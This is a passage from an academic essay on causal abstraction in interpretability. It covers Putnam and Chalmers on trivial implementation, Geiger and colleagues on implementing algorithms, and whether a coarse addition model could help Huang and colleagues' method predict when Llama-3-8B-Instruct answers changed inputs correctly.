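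Woodward later treated proportionality only as permission to use coarse variables, rather than a requirement. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, gives a central role to conditional irrelevance. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on this work, explains that some low-level details no longer matter once the high-level facts are given. M_XYZ passes this test at every complete layer of an accurate network, even one before any addition has happened, because the sum alone determines the answer.

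Proportionality also justifies only one of the two ways M_XYZ is coarse. Franklin-Hall distinguishes coarse values from unopened mechanisms. Giving the speed of a crashed car as "over 30 mph" instead of "50 mph" makes the value coarser. Connecting the gas pedal to the car's acceleration without describing the engine leaves a mechanism unopened. Woodward's definition of proportionality applies to the coarseness of values. For mechanisms, the more detailed account is better under interventionism, because we can use it to answer all the same questions and more. Proportionality therefore supports merging inputs that have the same sum, but gives no reason to leave out the additions.

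### Undivided states and separate parts

The dispute over when a physical system implements a computation also turned on how much structure the computation has. In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a simple machine defined by a list of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument, which works for a rock:

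1. Take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, so that in seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so each minute has its own set of states.
3. Label the rock's states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and the rest B.
4. Under these labels, the rock goes through ABABABA.

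The same relabeling works for any automaton without inputs. John Searle similarly claimed that a wall could implement WordStar, a word processor. As Egan explains, if every system implements every computation, computational explanations of the mind are trivial.

Chalmers replies that the labels describe only what the rock did in those seven minutes. To implement the automaton, the rock would also have to follow its rules in other circumstances, including the rules for states that never came up. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, later disputed this appeal to what would have happened.

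Chalmers also shows that the stricter requirement is still easy to meet. A clock and a dial are enough to implement any automaton without inputs. For automata with inputs, a system needs a dial, a record of its past inputs and the right outputs. For example, one machine outputs 0 for every number it receives. A second machine works out whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine implements the second, because each history of inputs leaves the record in a different state, and we can give that state whatever label the second machine requires. A network layer that is in a different state on every input works like this record. A researcher can attach any labels to P, as long as the labels determine the right answer.

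To rule out such cases, *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) uses automata whose states have several components. Each component has to correspond to a separate physical region, and the rules have to hold for every combination of component values. In one example, the automaton has 1,000 components that can each take ten values, which gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Each state imposes a condition on what happens next, so an arbitrary object has practically no chance of meeting all the conditions.

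The trick with the record still works in principle if every component stores the system's entire previous state. But a system with three components would then triple in size at each step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers concedes that such systems are logically possible and that a better definition would exclude them.

M_XYZ lacks the structure that Chalmers relies on, because its only intermediate variable is undivided. The model with separate variables for X + Y and Z has that structure, and setting the two variables from different source inputs tests it. But Chalmers doesn't require every computation to have components. Every physical system implements the automaton with a single state, and Chalmers calls this "no problem", since the definition would be empty only if every system implemented every computation. By the same reasoning, an accurate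 network implements M_XYZ. Chalmers also makes a point about explanation, that a description with components is often much more illuminating than the corresponding one with undivided states.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behavior

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger and colleagues, says that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system, possibly after we re-describe the system's variables. They accept this definition even though very flexible re-descriptions let almost any network implement any algorithm that solves its task. They argue that a true claim of implementation may still explain little.

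If someone wanted to explain one exactly specified behavior of one system at one time, Geiger and colleagues find it hard to imagine a better causal explanation than such an abstraction. This is too generous to M_XYZ because, even for someone who cares only about the 1,000 addition inputs, M_XYZ does not predict what happens when a researcher swaps Z alone.

They add that researchers almost never want to explain so little. Researchers observe a small sample of behavior and want to know what the system will do on other inputs, and perhaps how it will behave after further training. A task such as summarizing text also has no exact boundaries, so no list of inputs covers it.

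Their example is a child who solves the hierarchical equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. Suppose we explain this by saying that the child judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgments. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect success with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. If the child fails, we would conclude that the judgment about faces was not a judgment of sameness in general. A model whose only intermediate variable is the final answer also predicts success with arrows. But it doesn't identify the abilities that success depends on, so a failure wouldn't show what the child lacks.

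Geiger and colleagues conclude that for an algorithm to predict how a system handles new inputs, its variables should correspond to parts the system uses when it handles them. To predict the effects of further learning, we also need to know how the system learns. The requirement on variables doesn't exclude M_XYZ, because the network uses a complete layer on every input, and no mapping could be simpler. If prediction is the standard, the objection to M_XYZ has to be that it predicts too little.

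### What a trivial model could predict

Geiger and colleagues cite evidence from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). In that paper, Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would still answer correctly after an irrelevant change to a question. In the price task, for example, one change replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign.

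The most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a high-level model and a site that researchers have already found on ordinary inputs:

1. Run the network on the new input and store the state of the site.
2. Insert that state into several ordinary inputs that the network answers correctly.
3. Measure how well the results agree with the high-level model's predictions.

If they agree, the network seems to be handling the new input in its usual way, and the method predicts a correct answer.

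Huang and colleagues compared this method with the network's confidence in its answer and with a probe that predicts correctness from activations at the prompt's last token. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For confidence, the table shows the best of four versions.

| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
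|---|---|---|---|
| Price task, different currency | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Name task, different language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in 8 of the 10 changed settings. The probe scored higher on ordinary price questions (0.955 against 0.907), but it lost most of its advantage over guessing when the currency changed.

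Suppose a researcher aligns M_XYZ with a complete layer and uses it to predict the addition network's mistakes on numbers written as words. All seven high-level models always give the correct sum, so none of them alone can be used to predict which of the network's answers will be wrong. Any warning of a mistake has to come from the swaps.

With M_XYZ, the swaps can't reveal whether the network answers a new input correctly. Suppose it wrongly answers 15 to "four, five, seven". Inserting the complete layer from that input into a run on any ordinary input makes the network answer 15 again. For a model that runs in a single chain from the input through P to the output, Huang and colleagues compare the result of the swap with the network's own answer to the new input. The two match here, as they would if the network had correctly answered 16. Every new input therefore gets a perfect score, so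 the method can do no better than guess which answers are correct.

A second version of the method uses probabilities. Let V be the state of the site and B the state of everything outside it. The method estimates the probability of the answer Y by averaging over B:

P(Y | V) = E_B[ P(Y | V, B) ]

If the site is a complete layer, nothing outside it can affect the answer, so the average is the probability the network originally assigned to its own answer. With M_XYZ, counterfactual simulation therefore reduces to the confidence score, one of the methods it was supposed to improve on.

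M_XY can do more, because it also predicts the results of swaps. Suppose the network answers 16 to the same input, where Z is 7. The site for X + Y should then hold 9, and inserting its value into inputs where Z is 3, 1 and 8 should give 12, 10 and 17. If the network gives unrelated answers, it probably didn't reach 16 in its usual way, which is a reason to doubt the answer. The swaps can still miss some mistakes. If the network reads "five" as 4, it may answer 15 and store 8 at the site, and all the swaps will then fit its answer. The researcher would catch this mistake by working out the expected value of 9 from the input, which Huang and colleagues also allow.

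M_XYZ may have some predictive value at a narrower site. For example, a subspace that DAS found on numerals might not carry the whole sum when the numbers are written as words, in which case some swaps would fail. Huang and colleagues explain their method using a chain of the same shape as M_XYZ, with a subspace at a single token as its site.

Huang and colleagues also found that sites with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some sites in early layers had high IIA but predicted poorly on changed inputs. They think this is probably because the network easily computes what these sites hold whether or not its final answer is right. A copy of the input is the extreme case. They suggest choosing between two sites with similar IIA by how well each predicts correctness, and researchers could choose between two high-level models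 the same way.

But the experiments don't compare a coarse model with a detailed model of the same task. The closest case is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, for which researchers have only a very incomplete high-level model. On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, below the 0.810 for confidence. The missing detail may not explain the lower score, because MMLU also depends more on memorized facts than the price task does. Huang and colleagues changed only the inputs and never retrained the network, so their results don't show whether a good high-level model predicts behavior after further learning.
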